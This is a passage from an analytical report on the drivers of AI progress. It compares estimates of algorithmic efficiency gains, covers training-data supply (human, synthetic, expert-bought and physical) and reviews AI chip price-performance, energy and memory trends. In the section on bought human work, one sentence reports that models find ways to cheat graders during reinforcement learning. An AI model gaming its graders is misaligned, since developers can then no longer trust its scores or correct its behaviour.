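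Most of the 3,360-fold gain comes from extending the curves far past the data. The LSTM runs reached only about $10^{17}$ FLOP, and the curves are extrapolated about five orders of magnitude beyond that. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, with performance at $10^{16}$ FLOP unchanged, the total could range from 485 to about 36,000 times. An earlier version of the paper put the total above 20,000, and some commentary from 2026 still uses that number. Engineers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in every variation that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

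Other work suggests that scale matters even more than they assumed. They counted mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network works on each piece of text, as a fixed 2x gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which this gain grows with compute, though their estimates of its size differ. One gives 7x at $10^{22}$ FLOP and the other 20x at $10^{20}$ FLOP.

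### The frontier and the models behind it

A method can raise the best capability available (frontier progress) or lower the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has (catch-up progress). Most of the high estimates of algorithmic efficiency are for catch-up progress.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) collected training compute estimates and MMLU-Pro scores for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. They split each score into parts due to compute, release date, developer and the individual model. The release date part captures progress that all developers share, while the developer part covers private methods and data.

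Algorithmic progress shared across developers had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute between the first period in the data, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. The midpoints of those periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the yearly gain was equivalent to about 3.5 times as much compute, and the compute needed for the same performance fell 71% a year. Microsoft's models, many of them small, used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers. Within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

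Compute explained 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues compared the best models of the first and last periods, Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85%. That is a rise of 2.5 in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, which works better than a percentage for scores near 0 and 100. Extra compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and developers' own methods 0.3, while GPT-4.5's low efficiency for an OpenAI model subtracted 1.3.

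This result probably overstates the role of compute. Training compute rose about 5,000-fold between the two models, which came out about 19 months apart. At the rate Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models, 4.1 times a year, it would have risen only about tenfold. Llama 2 was the best model of its period in the data set, but OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 several months earlier. In Mertens and colleagues' equation, a tenfold rise in compute adds about 0.8 log-odds, roughly the same as shared progress, so compute and shared methods might have contributed about equally on a more typical path.

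GPT-4.5's training compute is also an outside estimate. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such estimates, compute was still the main source of frontier gains. They left out reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before answering, because they had no data on how much compute those models use while running. Adding ten of them made frontier progress depend less on compute, though compute was still the main source.

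Catch-up was much faster. Among major developers, the compute needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold, from $10^{23.1}$ to $10^{21.4}$ FLOP. A model had reached that score by January 2023 and the data end in March 2025, so the compute needed fell at least 6-fold a year. Shared progress and developers' own methods contributed about equally. With small developers included, the total fall was almost 8,000-fold.

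*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates how fast the training compute needed to reach a given AI capability is falling. For each level of a combined index of AI tests, Scher listed the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, then fitted a line through them. The median line showed compute falling by a factor of 16 a year. When he weighted the levels by his own judgement, the factor was 60. He expects a factor of about 20 over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

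Distillation explains part of this speed. A developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, and analysts usually count only the small model's compute. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. But distillation only reduces the compute needed to reach an existing capability and does not produce a better model. Anson Ho notes that if no developer has trained a model with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, distillation does not let another $10^{25}$ FLOP run reach a higher capability. Developers who catch up therefore rely partly on the compute that others used to train frontier models.

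Estimates for the best models are still high. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on one capability scale. They used Meta's Llama models, which came in several sizes with the same training recipe, to estimate how much extra compute raises capability, and attributed the remaining improvement to algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency grew about 6-fold a year among models at the capability frontier, which cut the compute needed for a given capability by 83%. It grew about 9-fold a year among models that made the best use of their compute. The estimate for the capability frontier was 4-fold using Llama 2 and 20-fold using Llama 3.1. Ho, Denain and colleagues also assumed that gains from algorithms do not depend on scale.

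The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author J. Han found a much lower rate than Ho and colleagues in an experiment described in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They trained small models with public recipes and data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, better recipes and data together raised efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, which reduced the compute needed by 36% a year. The reasons they give for the difference include that some gains appear only at larger scale, and that they did not test tokenizers (the programs that split text into units) or AI-generated data.

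| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly factor | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Pre-training of small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 36% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, extrapolated, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 52% |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 65% |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress that developers share, 2022–2025 | about 3.5 | about 71% |
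| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Models at the frontier of capability | 6 | 83% |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho) | All training, best guess in 2026 | 10 | 90% |
| MIRI (Aaron Scher) | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 94% to 98% |

Anson Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He thinks several methods are unlikely to all point to rapid progress by chance, though he calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". In one comparison he cites, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did much better on a general knowledge test than its older GPT-3, which used the same training compute. That implies progress of 2 to 5 times a year. A rate of 10 times a year would mean a millionfold gain over the almost six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3, which he finds hard to reconcile with two designs that do not look that different. His main explanations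 are better data and gains that depend on scale.

Much of the distance between the top and the middle of the table comes from the distinction between catch-up and frontier progress. Mertens and colleagues found both that the compute needed to match an old score fell 50-fold and that progress at the frontier depended mostly on compute. That distinction cannot explain why estimates for pre-training alone run from 1.57 to 2.8 times a year, or as low as 1.12 with Whitfill's correction. Those estimates differ because of the scale of the models, the treatment of data and the statistical assumptions. Post-training widens the range further, because most of the lower estimates leave it out, and developers publish too little about its compute for anyone to fit a reliable trend.

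### Falling prices for AI use

Better methods also make finished models cheaper to run, separately from any change in training cost. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running each model in a set through standard tests between April 2024 and late 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens (short pieces of text) that a model read and wrote by the price per token. Comparing token prices alone would miss part of the cost, because reasoning models may have a lower price per token but write many more tokens.

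For a given score on tests of science and mathematics, the price of the best-value models fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Competition and cheaper chips can lower prices, as can better algorithms. To isolate the effect of algorithms, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so sellers have little room for a large profit margin. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices. Prices still fell by a factor of about 3 a year, which they attribute to algorithms.

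The price fell fastest for the hardest tasks. On a test of graduate-level science questions, it fell by a factor of 31 per year for the highest band of scores and 1.7 for the lowest. The coding test in the study had only 21 data points, too few to rule out no change. But the cost of running a whole test with a typical new model stayed flat or rose, because new models are larger and write longer chains of reasoning.

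The figure of 3 times a year matches Ho and colleagues' estimate for training, but the two may have different causes. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who says he has never trained a language model, argues that running costs fall mostly because of distillation. As the largest models improve, the small models distilled from them reach scores that once needed a large model. If he is right, further falls in running costs depend on continued spending on the largest models.

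### Progress at constant compute

Algorithmic progress would be easiest to rely on if it continued without any growth in training compute. A model in the appendix of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the extreme case in which it would not. The usual formula is that capability equals the quality of algorithms $A$ times training compute $T$. The alternative is

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

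where $C$ now stands for capability. If $T$ is 100 and $A$ is 20, capability is 2,000. Raising $A$ to 100 lifts it to 10,000. Raising $A$ to 1,000 then adds nothing, because the compute is too small to make use of the better algorithms. An analyst who saw $A$ and $T$ grow together for years could easily miss this limit.

Gundlach and colleagues found a related problem in the measurements. They considered a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that use the same methods but more compute each year. The models' algorithmic efficiency grows about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't grow when measured against ordinary Transformers, because they are always 2 times as efficient as those. Measured efficiency can therefore keep rising steeply against an old baseline after researchers have stopped finding anything new.

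Several estimates that hold compute fixed at a small scale are close to the pace of hardware. Patel and Han estimate a gain of 1.57 times a year, or 1.24 times if the data set also stays the same. Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain at $10^{16}$ FLOP at about 20 times over roughly a decade, or 1.35 times a year, compared with 32 times for Moore's law, or 1.41 times a year. Forethought's calculation at $10^{18}$ FLOP, based on an earlier version of that paper, gives a doubling about every 13 months, or about 1.9 times a year, and almost all of that gain came from the switch to the Transformer. Byrnes guesses that changes to the core training method since 2018, apart from the Transformer, have gained less than 10 times in total, or about 30% a year.

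These rates range from about 1.2 to 1.9 times a year, which means the compute needed falls by 19% to 47% a year. On a logarithmic scale, they are a fifth to three-fifths of Ho and colleagues' rate of 2.8. Growing compute probably accounts for much of the difference. But all the tests used small models and measured only pre-training, and the largest recent gains have come from post-training.

Anson Ho points out that models improved in the year before he wrote even though training compute didn't grow much. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. Forethought suspects that the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, in which a model learns from its successful attempts, depends on scale, because small models plateau early. No one has yet measured how the gain from this reinforcement learning changes with compute.

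Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about 4x a year. Byrnes suspects some double counting. When a company buys more chips, the connections between them often slow the whole system, and engineers then work to restore the lost speed. If analysts count that work as algorithmic progress and the new chips as growth in compute, they count one gain twice. Such improvements are also limited, because a chip cannot be busy more than 100% of the time.

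Improvements in algorithms spread like software. Once Hoffmann and colleagues published the Chinchilla rule, any developer could use it in its next training run on the chips it already owned. Most of the delay is in discovering improvements, which may depend on compute. According to Byrnes, the earlier rule probably lasted two years because the error mattered little until training runs became very large, and because finding it took many expensive runs. Much of the several-fold yearly gain has also come from using a few methods on more and more chips.

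## Data

Some estimates of algorithmic progress include the gains from better data, but data has limits of its own. Language models learn from text that people wrote for other purposes, text and exercises that other models generate, work that AI companies buy from experts, and measurements of the physical world. The supply of each grows at a different speed.

### Text that people have already written

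Developers measure text in tokens, each about 0.8 of an English word. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated how many tokens people have made public. Their estimate for the pages that search engines index, since updated to 2024, is about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Only 10% to 40% of that text is good enough to train on. However, developers can train on the same text several times, which Villalobos and colleagues treat as equivalent to having three to five times as much text. After both adjustments, Epoch AI estimates the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

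This stock grows by between 0% and 10% a year. The number of internet users rises only 2% to 4% a year, and each user seems to write about as much as before. The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens and were growing by 140% a year. Training sets growing at that rate double in size every nine or ten months, while the stock takes at least seven years to double. Villalobos and colleagues forecast that training sets would match the stock in size between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. Paying people to write more would hardly help. They calculate that 10 million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

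Among developers who publish figures, training sets stopped growing 2.4-fold a year long before the text ran out. Epoch AI lists 16 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 in April 2025. At that rate, training sets would have grown from Llama 3.1's 16 trillion tokens to about 120 trillion by November 2026. Instead, *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) 17 trillion, *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) 19.7 trillion and *K2-Horizon* (2026) 22 trillion.

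These four models come from smaller developers, and the leading companies may use far more data. Epoch AI's list has one outlier, 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but that figure was probably inferred from training compute. Islam and Zaman (2026) audited 41 releases of downloadable models in *What Carries Forward?* and found that developers gave the size of the training data for 37 of them but its mix of subjects for only three.

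The stock of human text grows like hardware, but more slowly. Methods for selecting from it improve like software, because developers can immediately apply a better filter to everything they have already collected.

### Data that models generate

The simplest way to make synthetic data is to have a model rephrase existing web pages, for example as questions and answers. The company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Arcee's Trinity models, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web text.

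Developers can also expand a small, trusted text. *It's All Training* (2026), from the company Pleias and several universities, describes how:

1. The researchers chose 58,698 Wikipedia articles, about 80 million tokens in all.
2. They trained two small models on examples that a much stronger model had helped to write. One learned to ask questions about a passage and the other to answer them with written reasoning.
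3. They ran both small models over every passage, varying the type of question, its difficulty, its language and the imagined user.

A stronger model wrote almost 80 billion tokens of training examples, about a thousand times as many as the starting data contained. Models trained on these examples came within 4.7 points of Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B on multiple-choice tests and within 0.7 points on open-ended ones, with 80 to 700 times fewer training tokens. They did much worse on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web. The token count also leaves out the data the stronger model was trained on before it could write good examples.

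Distillation, described in the previous section, is another way to make data. The developer sends questions to the large model, saves its answers, often with the reasoning, and trains the smaller model to reproduce them.

All these methods are software-like. They need only a model and chips that the developer already has, and the output is a file that anyone can copy. Nvidia's Nemotron collection supplied about 70% of the training data for Motif 3, or nearly 9 trillion tokens that Motif 3's developers did not have to gather themselves. No one has published a price series for synthetic text, but its cost should follow the price of running models, which has recently fallen by 80% to 90% a year for a given test score.

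The difficulty is therefore now diversity rather than quantity. About 10 trillion of the 22 trillion tokens behind K2-Horizon are synthetic, and its developers name diversity as their main constraint because synthetic text at that scale easily falls into a few repetitive patterns. Pleias had the same problem when it asked one large model for questions and only rotated the instructions. A worse version of the problem is model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on the output of other models gradually lose the rarer parts of human writing. Villalobos and colleagues report that mixing in human text reduces the damage, so the slow-growing stock of human text still matters.

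Synthetic data works best when a program can check it. The Pleias researchers made as many correct arithmetic exercises as they wanted by changing the numbers in about 3,000 problem templates and recomputing the solutions. Such exercises also suit the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, because a program can score each of a model's many attempts. Epoch AI found that on some tests reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer.

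An exercise, unlike a web page, stops being useful for training once models can reliably solve it. A model learns nothing from an exercise it always solves or always fails, because all its attempts have the same result. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter in January 2026, and developers told them that they want a success rate of at least 2% or 3% and may drop an exercise at around 70%. Better models therefore need harder exercises, and people have to write them in fields where no program can generate or grade them.

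### How much algorithmic progress is data progress

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) argues that better data accounts for much of the AI progress that forecasters call algorithmic, meaning the progress they don't attribute to compute. Its main example is Qwen3, which is far stronger than Llama 2, a model almost two years older, even though Millidge considers their designs and training methods practically identical. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 saw vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions similar to the tasks used to evaluate models. Millidge presents little detailed evidence and describes the essay as "theoretically just vibes", but he proposes testing the claim by training old and new designs on old and new data with compute held fixed.

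Patel and Han's experiment for the Dwarkesh Podcast is close to that test, because they paired each year's recipe with every year's data. At the largest scale they tried, switching from 2019 data to 2025 data helped as much as using 12 times the compute, and switching from 2019 to 2025 recipes helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute. These gains average 1.51 times a year for data and 1.24 times for recipes, which means the compute needed fell by 34% and 19% a year. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the total gain. The two gains were mostly independent, since a model that added them explained 88% of the variation in test scores.

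The experiment supports Millidge's conclusion but doesn't test the mechanism he stresses most. It didn't cover synthetic or expert-written data, and most of the improvement came from selecting better pages from the same web archive. The models were also small. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters more for small models, which have little capacity to waste, and that large ones may do better with more text of lower average quality.

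The Pleias experiment adds some evidence on synthetic data. The researchers trained identical 600-million-parameter models, one on Wikipedia and one on educational documents, then gave both extra training in answering test questions. A third model, trained on synthetic data, still led them by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests.

Data cannot explain every high estimate of algorithmic progress, however. Ho and colleagues' rate of 2.8 times a year is based on how well models predict text, and training data that resembles an exam may do little to improve that. Alex Fogelson, a co-author of Gundlach and colleagues' study, says that they also measured prediction error, not test scores, and do not claim that data must explain the gap they left unexplained. Anson Ho of Epoch AI adds that some studies find very fast progress even after trying to exclude distilled models and synthetic data. Millidge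 is probably right about test scores, at least for small models, but it is unclear whether the same is true of frontier models.

### Work bought from people

AI companies pay people to write expert answers, grade models and build reinforcement-learning environments. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, where a model can act. Each task adds an instruction and a grader that checks the result. Barber and Denain collected prices for tasks and environments. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) and *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, give more recent prices for human work.

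| Purchase | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One hour of a lawyer's time | $400 | PYMNTS |
| One record of a user's actions | 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) | Huxiu |
| One full record of a work task | about 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) | Huxiu |

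Spending has risen quickly. Sacra, which researches private companies, estimates that the annualized revenue of Mercor, a large supplier of expert work, was $34.6 million at the end of 2024, $760 million a year later and $3 billion in October 2026. Revenue therefore rose 22-fold in 2025 and almost 4-fold in the next ten months. According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, makers of AI models provided about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026. Mercor's growth may overstate the market's, since the company may have taken customers from rivals such as Scale AI and Surge AI.

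Developers still spend far more on compute than on data. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic alone was spending about $40 billion a year on compute. Training on a task can also cost more than buying it. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts at each task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens, or $480 per task for one training run. Using the task in five runs costs $2,400. Mechanize sells tasks and gains if customers pay more for them, but the arithmetic explains why a developer might prefer a good $2,000 task to a bad $200 one.

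Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work. Contractors may secretly use language models to write the answers, and graders often need many revisions before models stop finding ways to cheat them. Poor quality is common even in well-known datasets. Huxiu reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming tasks, after a check of 138 tasks found serious faults in 59.4% of them. It adds that Chinese buyers now test whether purchased data improves their models and blacklist suppliers whose data does not.

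Expert work is hardware-like to produce, because each new answer takes more of an expert's time. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (2026), and lawyers' rates do not fall as chip prices do. Output has grown several-fold a year because buyers spend more, while unit costs have not clearly fallen.

Once finished, the product can be copied like software. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* describes replicas of websites as one-time purchases that developers reuse for later models. Barber and Denain found that a supplier charges four to five times as much for exclusive rights as for a product it can also sell to competitors. AI could make producing the data more like software by helping experts write and check tasks, but quality control is difficult, which suggests that this is far from automatic.

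### Measurements of the physical world

Some facts are in no existing text, and no model can reliably generate them. Villalobos and colleagues expect that models will probably have to learn from the real world, including from experiments, to know more about it than people do. Collecting this data requires robots to move objects, laboratories to run tests, and doctors to see what happens to patients.

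Such data can still get cheaper quickly if collecting it only takes more or better instruments. DNA sequencing, for example, got cheaper faster than anything else in Farmer and Lafond's collection. A robot maker can likewise record twice as many hours by running twice as many robots. Both kinds of data depend on new machines, so they improve like hardware, even though the recordings are free to copy.

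Waiting is a harder limit. Suppose a clinical trial needs 12 months to recruit its patients and must then follow the last of them for 24 months, 36 months in all. Ten times as many hospitals could cut recruitment to just over a month, but the trial would still take about 25 months. Another tenfold increase would save only one more month. If a drug needed three such trials in sequence, they would take over six years, however many hospitals took part.

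A simulation can avoid the wait if it is accurate enough. DeepMind's AlphaZero could learn from games against itself because a program can apply the rules of chess or Go exactly. No program predicts a new drug's effects on a patient that well. Better models can reduce failed trials by identifying more promising drugs to test. Trial data still remains hardware-like, with a lead time that depends on the disease.

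## Chips

Unlike algorithms, chips improve like hardware, because a better chip helps only once someone has installed it. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed for drawing images and which do thousands of simple calculations at once. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that roughly 20 million AI chips had shipped by late 2025, about half of them from Nvidia. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and Amazon designs its own, called Trainium.

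### Calculation per dollar

Price-performance is the number of calculations per second that a dollar spent on chips buys. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown by 49% a year since 2023, after inflation, so the cost of a given amount of calculation has fallen by 33% a year. Epoch divided the total peak speed of all the chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid. Chips calculate faster with numbers stored in fewer binary digits, or bits, so Epoch multiplied each speed by the number of bits. Switching to shorter numbers therefore does little to raise a chip's measured performance.

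Price-performance improved unevenly, rising only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubling each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that followed the H100 chip of 2022. The 90% interval for the overall yearly gain is 36% to 66%. Epoch AI's earlier *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) estimated a doubling every 2.1 years, or 39% a year. That is inside the new interval, so the newer figure is weak evidence of a speed-up. The earlier estimate also used a different method, tracking chips at launch and counting only 32-bit calculation.

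In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found a similar rate over a longer period. Across 102 Nvidia chips released between 2007 and 2025, the number of 16-bit calculations per dollar rose by 41% a year, before adjusting for inflation.

| Measure | Period | Yearly factor | Yearly fall in unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation per dollar (Epoch AI, newest) | 2023–2025 | 1.49 | 33% |
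| Calculation per dollar (Epoch AI, 2023 estimate) | 2010–2023 | 1.39 | 28% |
| 16-bit calculation per dollar (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 2007–2025 | 1.41 | 29% |
| Calculation per watt (Epoch AI) | recent leading chips | 1.29 to 1.40 | 23% to 29% |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 2007–2025 | 1.06 to 1.08 | 5% to 7% |
| Transistors per dollar (Farmer and Lafond) | 38 years of data | 1.65 | 39% |

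All of these rates are slower than the historical 39% yearly fall in transistor costs, which is at the top of Epoch AI's interval. Over ten years, improvement of 1.49 times a year makes calculation 54 times cheaper, and improvement of 1.65 times a year makes it 150 times cheaper.

Prices also include profit. By Epoch AI's measure, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e in late 2025 bought 2.5 times as much calculation as a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300. That comparison uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners for the TPU but what customers pay Nvidia for the GB300, and Nvidia's profit margin is relatively high. If buyers switched from Nvidia's chips to cheaper ones of their own, measured price-performance would rise without any advance in chip technology.

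Buyers get more compute each year partly because chips improve and partly because they spend more. According to Epoch AI, buyers spent about 3.1 times as much on AI chips in 2024 as in 2023, and each dollar bought 1.23 times as much calculation. In 2025, spending grew more slowly, to 1.6 times the 2024 level, but each dollar bought 1.91 times as much calculation.

### Calculation per watt

Epoch AI puts the yearly gain in energy efficiency at roughly 40%, but it also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which is equivalent to 29% a year. In its example, Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much calculation per watt as the A100 of 2020, a gain of about 32% a year, which is closer to the lower figure.

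Del Sozzo and colleagues found a faster rate, 55% a year, for the best Nvidia chip of each year at 16-bit calculation. Nvidia first built circuits for 16-bit numbers during the period they studied, and those circuits gave a large one-time boost.

Chips have become more energy-efficient, but each one also draws more power. Nvidia's best chip drew 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 watts in 2025. According to Epoch AI, efficiency and price-performance have improved at about the same rate, so a dollar's worth of chips draws about as much power as it did before. Electricity use therefore rises roughly in line with spending on chips.

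### Memory bandwidth

A processor keeps most of its data in separate memory chips, and memory bandwidth is how much data can pass between the processor and those chips each second. Among the chips Del Sozzo and colleagues studied, 16-bit calculation speed rose by 62% a year and memory bandwidth by 23%. Each unit of bandwidth therefore has to supply data for about 32% more calculation every year, or 17 times as much after ten years.

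The two rates differ because most improvements inside a processor raise its calculation speed but not its bandwidth. Bandwidth depends on how many connections link the processor to its memory and how fast each one works. In 2016 Nvidia switched its main data-centre chips to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which has many more connections. The highest bandwidth among its chips more than doubled within a generation, from 333 to 732 gigabytes per second. But chips with HBM cost more, and bandwidth per dollar has risen by only 6% to 8% a year.

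The memory itself has also stopped getting cheaper at its old pace. HBM consists of stacked DRAM chips, which used to get cheaper by 36% a year. SemiAnalysis reports that the most common DRAM chip had first sold in high volume eight years earlier, at about $3 per gigabyte, and still cost about that much. At the old rate, its price would have fallen to about 8 cents.

Slow memory matters most when a finished model is running. To write each token, an ordinary language model uses all of its parameters, which the processor has to read from memory. An H100 can read about 3.3 terabytes per second, so it can read 66 gigabytes of parameters 50 times a second and write at most 50 tokens a second for each user. Doubling its calculation speed would not raise that limit. The chip can serve many users with each reading, but the record of each user's conversation also takes up bandwidth. During training,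 chips typically reach between 20% and 70% of their peak speed, partly because of memory.

Buyers have made up for slow progress per dollar by buying more chips. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of all AI chips shipped has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2022, which used most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

Peak calculation speed can also understate how much better a new chip is at running models. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li used an index that includes memory and communication between chips. By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit calculation grew 2.6-fold.

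The size of such gains depends heavily on the test. On coding tasks for agents, Nvidia measured up to 30 times as much output per megawatt from its newest system, Vera Rubin, as from the GB300 system (Koparkar, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, 2026). In the September 2026 round of MLPerf, a public set of speed tests, Vera Rubin was 95% faster than the GB300 (HardverFokusz.hu, *MLPerf Inference v6.1*, 2026). The first figure is for output per unit of power and the second is for speed. The coding tasks also put an unusual load on memory because agents keep long records. Nvidia chose its own test and reported the best case, so the public result is a safer guide to ordinary use.

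### Where the gains came from

Nvidia's William Dally said at a workshop that the speed of a single chip running AI models rose 5,000-fold between 2012 and 2024, about doubling each year (National Academies, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions*, 2025). Four kinds of change contributed, and chip designers cannot repeat all of them.

**Smaller transistors.** Chipmakers name each manufacturing generation by a length in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for smaller transistors. *Defying Moore*, an article in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, estimates what a move from 12nm to 3nm would do for AI if nothing else changed. It divides a model's running time into three parts and speeds up each one separately:

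$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{\dfrac{r_{c}}{s_{c}} + \dfrac{r_{b}}{s_{b}} + \dfrac{r_{l}}{s_{l}}}$$

Here $r_c$, $r_b$ and $r_l$ are the shares of time limited by calculation, memory bandwidth and delays in small steps, and each $s$ is the speedup of that part. For a language model, these shares are about 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10. A 3nm chip has room for 6.7 times as many calculating units, each about 2.2 times as fast, so $s_c$ is 14.5. Smaller transistors do not speed up the link to memory, so $s_b$ is 1. If $s_l$ is 2.6, the square root of 6.7, the sum is 0.044 + 0.26 + 0.039, or 0.343, and the model runs 2.9 times as fast.

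Three manufacturing generations would traditionally have given a gain of 8 times. Without better memory, the speed-up could not exceed 3.8 times even if calculation were infinitely fast, because the 26% of the time spent on memory transfers would remain. New chips usually come with better memory, so the estimate isolates the transistors' contribution and does not predict how fast a 3nm chip will be. When the researchers tested the formula on two Nvidia chips, it overestimated the speed-up for five of six AI programs.

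Smaller transistors no longer save much money. A processed silicon wafer costs 2.6 times as much at 3nm as at 12nm, but each transistor costs half as much. Almost all of that saving came before the step from 5nm to 3nm, which cut the cost per transistor by only 4%. Chipmakers can repeat this kind of improvement, but each round now brings a smaller gain.

**Shorter numbers.** Dally credited most of the past decade's gains to shortening numbers from 32 bits to 4, not to smaller transistors. Halving the length roughly doubles a chip's speed and halves the data it has to fetch from memory. Model developers found the loss of precision acceptable. Dally called this source of gains largely used up, and Epoch AI agrees that most of the easy gains were gone by 2025. Designers could halve the length only twice more, from 4 bits to 1.

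Shorter numbers also make the newest price-performance figures harder to interpret. Nvidia's B300, the chip in its GB300 systems, does 14,000 trillion calculations a second on 4-bit numbers but 4,500 trillion on 8-bit ones. Epoch AI's measure multiplies speed by number length, which gives the chip scores of 56,000 and 36,000. A buyer whose model needs 8-bit numbers gets about a third less performance than the higher score suggests.

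**Specialised circuits.** Most of the calculation in AI models is multiplying large tables of numbers. An ordinary GPU core does one multiplication and one addition per step. In 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores, which multiply two four-by-four tables in one step, doing 64 multiplications and 64 additions. Together with circuits for 16-bit numbers, tensor cores made Nvidia's chips roughly ten times as fast at 16-bit calculation.

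Such circuits take up space that other uses need. Scientific simulations often rely on 64-bit numbers, and AMD's best chip of 2025 was 63 times as fast as Nvidia's at 64-bit calculation. Once designers have given most of a chip to AI, they have little space left to reassign. *Defying Moore* argues that they could still specialise chips further, and proposes a 12nm design that, in its modelling, outperforms Nvidia's 7nm and 5nm chips on AI tasks. But a highly specialised chip can lose its value if developers change how models work. For this reason, Vivienne Sze of MIT warned at the same workshop against building particular models into hardware.

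Dally expects the next large gains to come from skipping calculations that involve zeros. Nvidia's chips can already do this when at least two of every four numbers are zero, which at best doubles their speed. Researchers still have to find ways to put that many zeros into a model without making it worse.

**Larger packages.** Chipmaking machines can print only a limited area at a time, and Nvidia's processors had come close to that limit. With Blackwell, Nvidia began joining two pieces of silicon into one chip. Designers can join more pieces, but buyers have to pay for the extra silicon. Between 2007 and 2025, the speed of Nvidia's best chip rose by 69% a year and its price rose by 23% a year. On a logarithmic scale, the higher price accounts for about two-fifths of the gain in speed.

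The gains from shorter numbers and specialised circuits, which include many of the largest, are therefore the hardest to repeat. It is reasonable to expect a slowdown, but none is visible in the data yet. Price-performance rose fastest in 2025, after Dally made his remarks.

### The research behind Moore's law

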